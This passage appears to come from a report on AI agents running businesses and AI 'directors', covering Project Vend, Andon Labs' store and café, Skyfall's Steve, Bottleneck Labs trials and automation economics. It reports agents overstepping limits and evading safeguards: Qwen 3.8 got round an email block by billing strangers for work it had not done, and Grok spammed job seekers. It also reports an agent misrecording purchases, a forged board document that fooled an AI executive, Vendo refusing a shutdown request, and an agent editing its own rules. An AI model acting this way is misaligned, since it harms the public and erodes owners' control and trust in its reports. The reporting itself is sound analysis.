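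*YC-Bench* makes an AI agent the chief executive of a simulated start-up whose employees are database entries. The company begins with $200,000 and eight staff, and the agent decides which contracts to accept. Three of 12 models ended the year with a profit, according to SuanNi's *How Top AI Models Survived a Year‑Long Virtual Startup Simulation*. The simulation omits the risk that employees will resign because the boss messages them at night, which turned out to be a problem when AI managed real employees.

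### Project Vend

Anthropic and Andon Labs followed simulated vending with a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, consisting of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a self-checkout tablet. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran the shop under the name Claudius for about a month in the spring of 2025. It chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers, who were Anthropic employees. It quickly found suppliers of unusual products and refused to sell harmful ones.

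Claudius lost money. An employee offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave a discount code to anyone who argued for one, and for a time told customers to pay into an account that didn't exist. It announced that it would abolish discounts, then brought them back within days. At one point it claimed it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and, without Claudius knowing, also acted as the wholesaler.

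Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and expanded to New York and London. Claudius got better tools, including a record of what it had paid for each item. It also got an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

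Cash probably deserves little of the credit. Discounts fell by about 80% after it arrived, and the number of items given away halved. But Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which cost the shop the whole price of a sale. It refused more than 100 of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. On some nights the two agents wrote to each other for hours about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic suggests that the business may have become profitable despite its chief executive. The models, tools and instructions also changed during this phase, so Cash's effect can't be measured separately.

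Cash ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its weaknesses. The second approver in Sah and Stiglitz's example is a useful check only because it judges independently of the first. A firm that puts an AI executive in charge of AI managers built on the same model may be adding a check that rarely changes decisions. Anthropic found that written procedures worked better. When Claudius had to research the price and delivery time before answering a customer, its quotes became higher and more realistic.

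The agents also did badly with customers who set out to trick them. Futurism reports that a vending agent in the *Wall Street Journal*'s newsroom, which had its own AI chief executive, started with $1,000 and ruined the business by ordering a PlayStation 5, bottles of wine and a live fish. The journalists also forged a document in which the board suspended the chief executive's power to approve spending. The AI chief executive accepted it, and everything in the machine became free. An AI executive that answers to a board needs a reliable way to tell which instructions come from the board.

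### A store and a café with human staff

In the spring of 2026, Andon Labs let AI agents manage people. Its San Francisco store, Andon Market, opened with a budget of $100,000 and a three-year lease. Il Sole 24 Ore reports that the store's manager, Luna, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and chose the furnishings, products and staff. Luna hired two full-time employees after phone interviews. According to AI Directory, Luna didn't tell applicants that it was an AI.

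The store's goal was to make a profit, although Andon Labs called it an experiment and said it did not expect to make money from it. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reported that within two weeks Luna had made mistakes with work schedules and placed large, unnecessary orders. Luna predicted a profit within three months, which the founders thought unlikely. *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, described growing revenue after 13 days but acknowledged that novelty brings people in only once. In September an SFGate reporter found the store without customers and losing money fast, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). Schäfer's *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* also reported losses, though the employees were content.

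In August the store dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had written a policy on lateness but forgot it and had to be reminded. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that Luna issued repeated warnings and recommended the dismissal, which people then reviewed and carried out. Headlines that credited the AI with the firing left out the part people played.

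The Stockholm café opened in mid-April with a budget of about $21,000. Its AI manager, Mona, ran on Google's Gemini and sent instructions to human baristas over Slack. Mona arranged the electricity, advertised jobs, opened accounts with wholesalers and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. Landymore (2026) reports in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop* that less than a month after opening, the café had taken $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000, some of it on one-time setup costs.

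Daily operations went worse than the setup. Mona ordered 3,000 rubber gloves and 6,000 napkins, and on some days it failed to order bread in time, so the baristas had to take sandwiches off the menu. Andon Labs blamed the model's limited context window, because Mona lost access to earlier orders once they fell outside it. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of Mona ordering 120 eggs for a café with no stove. The baristas displayed such purchases on a "Hall of Shame" shelf. Willison also criticizes the experiment for burdening people who had not agreed to take part.

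Mona also caused problems for the staff. According to Nova News' *Can AI chatbot Mona run a coffee shop?*, one barista told a reporter that the pay was good but that Mona sent messages at all hours of the night, forgot holiday requests and regularly asked him to pay for supplies himself. The café nevertheless passed a government labor inspection.

In its first weeks the café drew 50 to 80 curious customers a day. Tuutti (2026) found in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that by November the café recorded fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days the fees for running Mona equaled or exceeded revenue. The loss may have been bad luck, since plenty of cafés with human managers fail too and Andon Labs ran no human-managed café for comparison, but luck does not explain the gloves or the forgotten bread.

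Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, accepts that the agents do better in simpler businesses. According to *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026), he said in June that he doubted people could run the vending machine in Anthropic's office much better than AI. He described the store and the café, with their contractors, baristas and city regulators, as messier. Vendo, an agent his company set up for about 25 journalists at *Fortune*, did well with single tasks but lost track of orders when dozens came in at once. It recorded some items as bought that it had not bought, then ordered everything the night before the event.

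### Skyfall AI's acquisitions

Taking over a business that already has paying customers is easier for an AI than launching a new café. In July 2026 the start-up Skyfall AI announced that it would spend up to $1 million to buy a small software or e-commerce company and try to double that company's revenue in six months. The AI would oversee pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, and people would gradually do less (Gil, 2026, *This Startup Wants to Buy a Company*). Skyfall had reason to be cautious, because human players had done several times better than the leading AI agents in its own theme-park simulation.

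By November, Skyfall AI had bought three small digital businesses and put them under a network of agents called Steve. The first business's monthly revenue grew by 127.7%. The second's was still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third had joined too recently to judge, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired*. Skyfall AI presents the second as a success because its revenue had been falling for five years and has stabilized.

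The first result is the best from any of the real trials and came within a single quarter, but it is hard to interpret. Skyfall keeps the names of the businesses private and reported growth but not profits or starting revenue. Growth of 127.7% could mean that a business went from $1,000 a month to $2,277, and a human buyer might have done the same by raising prices or advertising more. Steve had been running two of the businesses for only a little over two months.

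Steve's agents had trouble dividing responsibility, as Srinivasan and colleagues' coding teams did. During a website update, the agent in charge of growth passed the job to an engineering agent, which passed it back. Neither took responsibility for it, and one lacked the access it needed. Steve then changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent settles such disputes.

Skyfall calls Steve the first AI chief executive, but a human owner still sets the direction and makes the most important decisions. Before Steve acts, a "policy engine" checks the type of decision, the money involved and the effect on customers. It then allows the action, allows it and notifies the owner, asks for approval, or blocks it. For example, Steve could pay refunds of up to $30 on its own and hold larger ones for the owner. The larger refunds would be at level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. The owner sets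 some of the engine's rules, and the system has learned others over time. Skyfall says Steve's changes to itself must stay within the owner's limits, so the owner's control depends partly on whether the learned rules ever loosen the owner's.

### Businesses started from nothing

Agents have done worst when they had to find customers themselves. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the model took over a simple iPhone app for 24 hours, with a computer, a bank account and the instruction to grow the business as much as possible. It improved the code, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach customers. The app went from 61 users to 66, earned nothing and lost $447.

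In *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), Bottleneck Labs describes repeating the experiment with seven models in September. Each got $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours none had any revenue, and together they had cost nearly $3,200, mostly in fees for running the models. Most of the agents put themselves to sleep for the majority of the time. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it, so it began sending invoices instead, billing strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and sent them spam. Bottleneck Labs voided the invoices and disabled the email accounts.

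Andon Labs tested newer models in its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, which banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds. Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 per business and no human help. All 15 businesses had lost money after 77 hours, according to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026). One that sold funeral programs made two sales and lost $503. Astra came first with an average loss of $89, because it spent little on advertising and sold nothing. Fable 5.2 took in $698 but lost an average of $203 per business, according to SnipVote's *Make Me a Million-Bench* (2026).

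Few human founders make a profit in their first three days either. The trial showed that the agents could open a shop and take payments, but it was too short to show whether advertising would have paid for itself. It also ranked the most passive model first, and a board that judged its chief executive on three days' profit would get similar passivity.

### What people kept in their own hands

In all of the real trials, people supplied the money and chose the goal, which was always some form of profit or growth. No AI had to decide how much profit to give up to treat customers or staff better, unless a person had written that into its instructions. The sums were also small. The store had the largest budget of the Andon Labs businesses but only two employees, compared with the claims firm's 1,111.

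People also kept the powers that would matter most if something went badly wrong. Andon Labs is the legal employer of the San Francisco staff and guarantees their pay, and it would have intervened if Mona had set wages too low. The company could also switch its agents off. When a *Fortune* employee asked Vendo to shut itself down and hand control to a person, it refused. That was arguably correct, since a customer has no right to shut the agent down, but it would be dangerous for the agent to refuse the same request from its owner.

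Many of the corrections came from people who weren't formally responsible for supervising the AI. An Anthropic engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and Seymour Cash enthusiastically approved the idea. Another employee then pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When Claudius tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, a colleague told it that it had no authority to employ anyone and that the wage was below California's legal minimum. Both agents backed down immediately. In an AI-run organization with no human staff, such corrections would have to come from another AI, a customer or a court.

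## AI systems appointed as directors and chief executives

Several organizations have made symbolic appointments, giving an AI system a board seat or the title of chief executive but little to decide. The AI manager of the San Francisco store, by contrast, had a budget but no board seat. Most of what the public knows about the symbolic appointments comes from the organizations' own press releases, which don't always match what insiders and reporters said later.

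### VITAL at Deep Knowledge Ventures

On May 13, 2014, Deep Knowledge Ventures, a Hong Kong fund that invested in treatments for age-related disease, announced that it had put a program called VITAL on its board. VITAL searched databases of life science companies for signs that an investment would succeed. In the announcement, *Deep Knowledge Venture's Appoints Intelligent Investment Analysis Software VITAL as Board Member* (2014), the fund promised the software "an equal vote on investment decisions". The fund said it had already used VITAL in decisions about two start-ups, although it had licensed the software only eight days before the announcement.

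Press reports that week described a smaller role for VITAL. According to Governance Intelligence's *Appointing AI to your board* (2014), VITAL supplied its analysis before the five human partners made a decision, and the partners might suggest what type of company it should consider. The senior partner, Dmitry Kaminskiy, had also co-founded the research center that the software came from.

By 2017 Kaminskiy no longer said VITAL had an equal vote. In an interview that year, reposted by Appier as *Artificial intelligence gets a seat in the boardroom*, he said it had "observer status", but that the board had agreed not to make any investment without its corroboration. The fund had found that its data could predict which companies would fail but not which would succeed, so a veto made sense. Kaminskiy believed VITAL had saved the fund from going under by keeping it out of "overhyped projects".

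The veto gave VITAL more power than an equal vote would have, because it let the program block an investment that all five partners wanted. VITAL couldn't make the fund buy anything, though, and the partners could end their agreement at any time.

In August 2019, *At the crossroads of people and technology* (Landenberger, 2019) reported that the fund credited VITAL with better decisions than its human colleagues. A month later, *Learning to love the bot* (Kahn, 2019) reported that the fund had changed its focus and no longer used the software. The evidence that VITAL improved the fund's decisions comes from the fund.

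### Alicia T., Tang Yu and Mika

In October 2016 the Nordic technology company Tieto appointed an AI called Alicia T. to the leadership team of a new unit that sold data services, well below the company's board, according to Electronic Specifier's *AI appointed to the leadership of data-driven businesses unit*. FinTech Futures' *Alicia key to Tieto's AI leadership team* reports that Alicia T. could answer questions in conversation and cast votes, but that Tieto called it a basic construction. Its human colleagues could presumably outvote it. Finextra's *Tieto appoints bot to leadership team* quotes one of the unit's managers as saying they would "see where this project leads us". Coverage seems to have ended with the announcement, so it is unclear whether Alicia T. ever voted on anything important.

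In August 2022 the Chinese games company NetDragon made a virtual character named Tang Yu the "rotating CEO" of a subsidiary, Fujian NetDragon Websoft. Tang Yu's work was mostly administrative. Cheng (2022), in *AI-powered 'boss', staff getting along thanks to HK-listed firm*, reported that Tang Yu's team of AI systems managed 90% of the company's leave reviews, sent reminders, and issued about 1,300 rewards and demerits to staff. The head of NetDragon's digital human program told Cheng that Tang Yu would need to accumulate data for a long time before it could make decisions independently.

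NetDragon's figures are weak evidence of what changed after Tang Yu became chief executive. When Tang Yu won an award for virtual employees in April 2024, NetDragon (2024) credited its team with more than 300,000 approval forms and nearly 500,000 reminders. Cheng had reported the same totals 16 months earlier, and according to the commentary site Meta-Guide, they date from before the appointment.

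Skubis and Wodarski (2023), in *Humanoid Robots in Managerial Positions*, credit Tang Yu with raising NetDragon's market value by up to 10% in six months. By April 2026 the shares had fallen to roughly half their 2023 peak. Tang Yu is software that reviews leave requests, so it is unlikely to have caused either the rise or the fall. Skubis and Wodarski also mention a French television report in which a person could play Tang Yu by putting on special equipment, so its public appearances are poor evidence of what the AI can do. Meta-Guide reported in 2026 that Tang Yu still had the title, while people continued to run the parent company.

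On August 30, 2022, Dictador, a rum producer based in Poland, signed a contract with Mika, a physical robot made by Hanson Robotics, and called it the company's chief executive and official face. According to Skubis and Wodarski, its announced duties included a board seat and oversight of a collection of rare rums worth more than $50 million. *Polish spirits company appoints AI as CEO* (Morris, 2023) reports that Mika would mainly choose artists to design bottles, while people kept significant decisions such as hiring and firing. A news video on Dailymotion adds that Mika's decisions went to the board for final approval. Much of the press treated the appointment as new in September 2023, a year after Mika started. It is unclear whether the robot still has the job.

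### Aiden Insight and SKAI

The next two appointments were at much larger organizations. International Holding Company (IHC), the biggest listed company in the United Arab Emirates, announced in February 2024 that an AI called Aiden Insight would attend its board meetings. IHC (2024) described it as a non-voting observer that would analyze data, assess risks and monitor compliance. IHC (2024) reported that Aiden, at its first meeting that May, broke down the company's revenue and recommended ways to raise it and cut costs.

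Fortune (2024) reported that G42, which built Aiden, and its client IHC both belonged to the business empire of Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, who also chaired IHC. A director who doubted Aiden's advice would have been questioning software from another of the chairman's companies.

A year later, IHC (2025) named a different developer, aleria, and wrote that Aiden was also "executing strategic tasks", which could mean anything from drafting a plan to carrying one out. Aletihad's *International Holding Company unveils next-gen AI observer* (2025) reported a second version that May, which still had the title of observer.

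Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund, Samruk-Kazyna, went further, at least formally. Its *First in the Region* (2025) presented SKAI, a neural network, as an independent board member with voting rights. SKAI analyzes regulations and the board's decisions since 2008. It took part in its first meeting that autumn, when the board, chaired by the prime minister, discussed the fund's results for the first nine months of the year, according to the Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors*.

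Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* still listed SKAI in August 2026, along with seven people. If everyone votes and all votes count equally, SKAI's vote can at most turn a four-to-three result into a tie. The fund also doesn't seem to treat SKAI as an independent director in the usual sense. It has counted four independent directors on a board of eight, and all four are people.

Albania made a similar appointment in government. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, named an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would take charge of public tenders. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting Diella up and running it.

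Skyfall AI's Steve, which got the title of chief executive in 2026, differs from these systems because it does run businesses.

### Why the titles carry little legal weight

Many company laws require directors to be natural persons, meaning human beings. Section 141(b) of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which governs most of the largest American companies, requires this of every director. Hong Kong is less strict. Section 457 of its Companies Ordinance requires most private companies to have at least one director who is a natural person, so another company can also hold a seat, but a program can't because it is neither a person nor a company. Duke University's *When Machines Call the Shots* (2023) describes VITAL's observer status as a way around the law, and University of Oxford (2017) points out that VITAL never legally became a director. These rules don't stop human directors from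 doing whatever a program recommends.

### A test for claims about AI directors

Three questions help to show whether an appointment gives an AI system any power:

- Does the system hold a vote or a budget?
- Does it get information that people have not selected?
- Does the organization carry out its decisions without a person adopting them first?

A board vote alone can give an AI very little power. Suppose the claims firm gives an AI a seat and a vote on its board, but the chief executive's staff choose which papers it reads. The staff can influence its vote by leaving out the page about rising complaints. If the AI can read every claim and complaint directly, the staff lose that influence, but the other directors can still outvote it. But an AI that reads the same records and sets the next day's prices has a great deal of power, even without a title.

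| System | Vote or budget? | Information people have not selected? | Decisions carried out without a person adopting them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITAL | Announced in 2014; by 2017 an observer with a veto | Partly: it searched databases, but partners could suggest what to consider | Only refusals, while the partners kept their agreement |
| Alicia T. | A vote in one unit's leadership team | Unclear | No sign of it |
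| Tang Yu | No sign of either | Probably, from staff records | Possibly, for routine matters such as leave |
| Mika | A board seat and oversight of the rum collection, both announced | Unclear | No: the board had the final say |
| Aiden Insight | No vote | Unclear | Not as an observer; the "strategic tasks" of 2025 are undefined |
| SKAI | A vote, according to the fund | Partly: it analyzes rules and past board decisions | No: the board decides as a whole |

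None of the six clearly passes all three parts. Tang Yu may come closest on the last part, but only for decisions that a junior administrator could make. VITAL probably had the most influence over strategy, but as an observer without a vote. The AI manager of the Stockholm café did better than any of the six because it had money to spend, dealt directly with wholesalers and placed its own orders.

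### Publicity or preparation

The simplest explanation for these titles is publicity. In Business Insider's *A Venture Capital Firm Just Named An Algorithm To Its Board*, Charles Groome of Deep Knowledge Ventures said the goal was "to draw attention" to VITAL's development into an independent decision maker. Morris called Mika's appointment a PR stunt and noted that Dictador had recently used digital tokens to promote its rum. Most of the other companies also had something to promote. Tieto's new unit sold data services, NetDragon had built Tang Yu with its own technology, and Aiden came from a company under the same control as IHC.

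A company that only wants better decisions doesn't need to give its software a title. According to the 2017 interview, hedge funds and investment banks were using AI to analyze risk well before VITAL. They did so without announcing it publicly.

But appointing an AI as a publicity stunt can make a later transfer of power easier to accept. *A New Governance Paradigm is Necessary for AI-Powered Boards* (Kole, 2024) treated Aiden as a potential "game changer" for boards and regulators, even though it had no vote. In The Astana Times' *Kazakhstan Unveils Region's First AI-Powered Board Member with Voting Rights*, Samruk-Kazyna described SKAI's appointment as the point when "technology and people are starting to make decisions together". A board used to hearing from an AI at every meeting may find it easy to start following its advice by default.

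Stories about these appointments can also keep circulating after the appointments end. AICD's *Alan Finkel AO on robo-directors and artificial general intelligence* reports that Australia's chief scientist told company directors in 2019 that VITAL was still on the board and was a success. Kahn reported later that year that the fund had abandoned it. A company that wants to give an AI real authority can cite such precedents, and few listeners will check what the earlier systems did.

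There is little evidence so far that this has happened. Kahn found no rush to copy Deep Knowledge Ventures in the five years after VITAL's appointment, and Meta-Guide reported that no other major Chinese company had followed NetDragon by 2026. Aiden is the only one of the six whose duties seem to have grown, and the evidence for that is IHC's own press releases. One reason for the slow uptake may have been a lack of training data. Brian Uzzi, a management professor, told Kahn that firms make too few big strategic decisions to train an algorithm on. That is less of an obstacle for language models, which learn from far more than one firm's history.

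Publicity is therefore a better explanation for the appointments made so far than any plan to hand over power. Whatever the motive, a title is poor evidence of which stage of delegation a company has reached. For NetDragon, the amount of work done by AI is much better evidence than Tang Yu's title. SPDB International's *网龙（777.HK）* reports that more than 200 "AI employees" were doing 25% of the work in the company's games business by April 2026, and that management hoped to raise that to 50% during the year.

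AI can also influence a board that has only human members. *2025 wrapped* (Lin, 2025) describes tools sold by the software company Diligent that help directors find what matters in their board papers. Diligent now advertises a product called "AI Board Member". If such a tool leaves a failing subsidiary out of its summary, directors who read only the summary may never discuss that subsidiary.

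## Whether managers or frontline workers are automated first

The five stages start with frontline work and end with the chief executive. But Uber automated the management of its drivers first, while people still drive the cars. Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher, wrote two versions of a scenario in which companies come to be run by AI, one where management is automated first and one where engineering is. There are good arguments for both orders.

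### The case for the frontline

Frontline tasks are usually easier to specify and check. The claims firm's 1,000 handlers settle about 12,000 claims a day, so the firm can run an agent on last month's claims and compare its settlements with the handlers' to quickly learn how often it goes wrong. The chief executive might decide once in five years whether to enter a new line of business, and nobody can rerun that decision to see how an AI would have done. Frontline mistakes also tend to be cheaper. The firm can reopen a claim it underpaid by $500, but it can't easily get out of a three-year contract.

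Another reason is that people rarely choose to automate their own jobs. A chief executive who replaces handlers with agents keeps their own job and may earn a bonus for it. In Drago's model, AI replaces staff from the bottom up and reaches executives last, if at all. The slowdown in junior hiring is consistent with the first step in his model.

But self-interest only protects the people who make the decision. Executives at Amazon, Block and Cloudflare were willing to cut middle managers. Self-interest is therefore a good reason to expect executives to be automated last, but it gives little reason to expect handlers to be automated before supervisors.

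### The case for management

Managers work mostly with information, while much frontline work is physical. A company replacing 1,000 couriers needs 1,000 machines that can climb stairs and find the right door. It needs only one system to replace the people who schedule the couriers, and adding another courier to that system costs very little.

Senior staff are also paid more, so automating one of their jobs saves more money, but there are so few of them that the total savings are limited. If the claims firm pays handlers $60,000 a year and directors $200,000, its ten directors cost $2 million a year and its handlers $60 million. Automating one in 30 handler jobs would save about as much as automating all ten director jobs.

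Some chief executives say AI could do their own jobs. Google's Sundar Pichai called the job "maybe one of the easier things" for an AI to do one day, though he didn't specify which parts of the job he meant (Fortune, 2025). Sebastian Siemiatkowski of Klarna wrote that "AI is capable of doing all our jobs, my own included". OpenAI's Sam Altman predicted at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that superintelligence would eventually run a large company better than any human could, including him (Angelo, 2026).

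Of the three, only Pichai suggested that the chief executive's job might be easier to automate than others. Altman was talking about a system that could presumably do everyone else's job too. All three know the job well, but they run companies that sell AI or have promoted their use of it. The bankruptcies in CEO-Bench and the losses at Andon Labs' store and café suggest that the job is still hard for AI.

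### What GDPval measures

Researchers often try to predict automation from exposure, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or affect. The best-known direct test is OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations in the nine largest sectors of the American economy. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work. The occupations include several managerial ones, such as administrative services managers, community association managers, and supervisors of police and production workers, but not chief executives.

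For 220 of the tasks, experts in the same occupation compared an AI's work with a professional's without being told which was which. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, did at least as well as the professional 47.6% of the time. OpenAI reports that by April 2026 the figure was 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. EconoTimes (2026) reports that OpenAI published no score for its later GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently on GDPval tasks, ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first, but its lead over Meta's Muse Wonder and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is well within the margin of error.

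These scores can't show whether managers or frontline workers are more exposed. Patwardhan and colleagues break down the results by sector and occupation but not by rank. They also included only occupations in which at least 60% of tasks were digital, which leaves out most of the physical frontline work that the argument for managers being automated first depends on.

The test covers documents that managers produce but leaves out much of their other work. A retail executive who contributed tasks mentioned revenue forecasts, competitor analysis and presentations for other executives. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that depend on communication between people or on extensive unwritten knowledge, such as settling a dispute between two departments. The instructions also supplied the full context. When the researchers cut them to 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it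 struggled to work out the context it needed. That weakness probably matters more for managers' work, since managers spend much of their time finding out what needs doing.

### Why exposure does not predict replacement

A job can have a high AI exposure score without anyone being replaced. Ide and Talamàs (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, cite an estimate that AI models could soon affect more than half of the tasks in 46% of jobs. To replace workers, a firm must also adopt the AI, give it the task and then decide that it needs fewer people. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* treats these as separate steps, and a firm can stop at any of them. For example, if cheaper claims handling wins the firm more clients, it may keep all its handlers.

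Checking AI's work also uses up much of the time it saves. GDPval's tasks took professionals an average of 404 minutes to do and 109 minutes to review. GPT-5 produced its work about 90 times faster than a person. But Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that if an expert reviewed everything and redid whatever wasn't good enough, the whole process would be only 1.12 times as fast as working without AI. With GPT-5.5's higher score and the same review time, their formula gives a figure of about 2.3.

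Harder tests also give much lower scores. The two models that lead Epoch AI's own index of AI capabilities both fell short of an employee's standard in Hong's test. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested models in 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance, and the best model scored 12%. They think it is a mistake to choose tasks by their share of the economy, because they expect AI revenue to come first from the fields where the most capable models pay off best. They deliberately left out insurance, government and real estate. If they are right, the order of automation may depend more on a firm's industry than on an employee's rank.

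### How the AI's knowledge changes the order

Ide and Talamàs add AI to Garicano's model, in which workers pass hard problems up to experts. Each person's knowledge level is the share of problems they can solve.

All AI agents in the model have the same knowledge level, and they are so plentiful that people's time is the scarce resource. If agents can work alone, their effect depends on how much they know:

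- **Agents that know as much as workers** take over routine work. Because routine work is now cheap, firms want more experts to help with it, and the most knowledgeable workers become experts. In the claims firm, the best handlers would start supervising agents.
- **Agents that know as much as experts** make expert help cheap. Firms then want more workers who can use it, and the least knowledgeable experts go back to routine work. Some supervisors would return to settling claims.

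So as AI improves, the pressure could move from the frontline to the experts above it.

The result changes again if AI can only give advice, whether because of technical limits or the law. Such an AI competes with the experts but can't take over the workers' jobs, so the least knowledgeable people tend to gain the most. A rule that a person must settle every claim would therefore protect handlers and put more pressure on supervisors. According to the model, it would also reduce total output.

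Ide and Talamàs offer some anecdotal support for the model's prediction about AI with a worker's knowledge. In a 2022 survey, lawyers who work on mergers reported that AI had taken over routine document review and that junior lawyers had moved on to more complex work.

The model is a better guide to specialists than to managers, because its experts only answer questions and don't assign work, evaluate people or take responsibility for results. In the main version, nobody loses a job, because Ide and Talamàs assume there is more work than people and AI can do together. In an extension without this assumption, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed, and the most knowledgeable people handle the problems it can't solve. A claims firm has a limited number of claims, so the extension may describe it better, and the extension supports the view that frontline workers are automated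 first.

### How risk can reverse the order

*The Human-AI Substitution Principle* leaves knowledge aside and compares costs. A firm saves money by giving a task to AI if

*C*′ + *λR*′ < *C* + *λR*,

where *C* is the cost of using a person, *R* is the risk that comes with that person, *C*′ and *R*′ are the same quantities for the AI, and *λ* converts risk into money. The AI's risk includes unreliable work, breaches of regulations and damage to the firm's reputation. The model assumes that people cost more at each higher rank, so if AI's cost and the risks were the same at every rank, the firm would gain most by replacing the chief executive.

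Risk can turn this around. Suppose the claims firm estimates the annual effect of replacing one person at each of three ranks:

| Job | Pay saved, minus the cost of the AI | Extra risk from using AI, in money | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handler | $40,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |
| Director | $160,000 | $150,000 | $10,000 |
| Chief executive | $500,000 | $900,000 | −$400,000 |

If the firm ignored the risk column, it would replace the chief executive first and the handlers last. Including risk reverses the whole order, and the firm would lose money by replacing the chief executive. The risk figures are the hardest to estimate, because a firm can learn from thousands of past claims but only a few past chief executives.

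Middle managers are the most exposed only if replacing them is also feasible enough compared with replacing the people above and below them. The paper multiplies the saving from replacing each rank by a factor for how feasible replacement is, which is usually lowest at the top. In the example, the saving before risk is about 3.1 times as large for the chief executive as for a director, and four times as large for a director as for a handler. Directors are the most exposed if replacing one is more than 3.1 times as feasible as replacing the chief executive, and replacing a handler is less than four times as feasible as replacing a director. The paper assumes this pattern rather than deriving it from the costs, so it doesn't predict that middle managers will be automated first.

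The formula also applies to individual tasks, while the table treats each job as a single unit. AI could take over a director's scheduling within a year, and the director could keep making the decisions about people for much longer.

### Jobs that outlast their work

Laws and owners often require a particular person to answer for a decision. Delaware requires directors to be human, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and the finance chief of a company listed in the United States to certify its financial reports. Knowingly certifying a false report is a crime. Owners may also want someone they can question, sue or dismiss, and dismissing an AI would not deprive it of a salary.

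Such rules protect the post better than the work. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* shows that if a rule requires people to do a minimum share of a task, and AI is cheaper even after allowing for risk, the firm will have people do exactly that minimum. For a financial report, that might be reading a summary and signing. A chief executive could keep the title, salary and legal liability for years after AI has taken over most of the decisions. Job counts would then make executives appear to be automated last, even if AI had taken over their work before much of the frontline's.

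### Which order fits which firm

Software companies are likely to automate frontline workers before managers, because code is digital and automated tests catch many mistakes. At the firm that He and colleagues studied, AI wrote about 90% of the code changes while people still set the goals. Many developers now direct AI agents, much as the best workers become experts in Ide and Talamàs's model.

Warehouses are more likely to automate management before frontline work. Amazon's software was recording workers' output and issuing warnings while people still fetched and shelved items. Robots could change this, but a company has to buy and install each one, whereas it can extend its management software to another building fairly cheaply.

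Platforms such as Uber used software to manage workers from the start, so they never had many line managers to replace, and counts of lost jobs don't capture this automation of management. Drivers may be replaced next if self-driving cars become cheap enough.

Offices such as the claims firm are harder to predict, because handlers and managers both work mainly with information. The firm will probably hand over its easy claims first, because it can test an agent on them cheaply. It might hand over scheduling and reporting next, while people still handle the hard claims and disputes.

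### Who is left to notice errors

If frontline workers are automated first, the remaining managers see samples and totals. At an insurer, they may notice that repair costs rose by 3% in March, but they are less likely to notice that two customers sent in photographs of the same dented car, which a claims handler might have spotted while reading the second claim. The problem will get worse as managers who once settled claims themselves retire.

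If AI replaces managers first, the remaining workers see its mistakes up close but may have no power to correct them. The baristas at the Stockholm café could see that Mona's 120 eggs were useless, but Mona did the ordering. Each worker also sees only a small part of the business, and so may not know whether a mistake is isolated or widespread.

The two kinds of firm therefore need different safeguards. A firm that automates its frontline could keep some people settling claims by hand, so it always has staff who can recognize a bad settlement. A firm that automates its managers could have workers report to a person who can overrule the software.

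## Outsourcing as a precedent for losing the ability to direct

An insurer that automates claims settlement can lose the staff who recognize a bad settlement. Manufacturers took a similar risk when they started buying from suppliers what they used to make. Suppliers differ from AI in important ways, but decades of outsourcing offer some evidence of what happens to a company's judgment after it stops doing the work itself.

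### The hollow corporation

In March 1986, Business Week wrote about the "hollow corporation", a company that has contracted out most of the work it once did itself and keeps mainly its brand, finance and coordination. Business Week's *Can America Compete?* (1987) described the strategy as a way to escape high American wages and rigid work rules by buying most components, and even whole products, abroad. It said this might raise profits for a while, but companies could lose the ability to manufacture and innovate. It quoted Stephen Cohen, who was about to publish a book on manufacturing: "You can't control what you can't produce."

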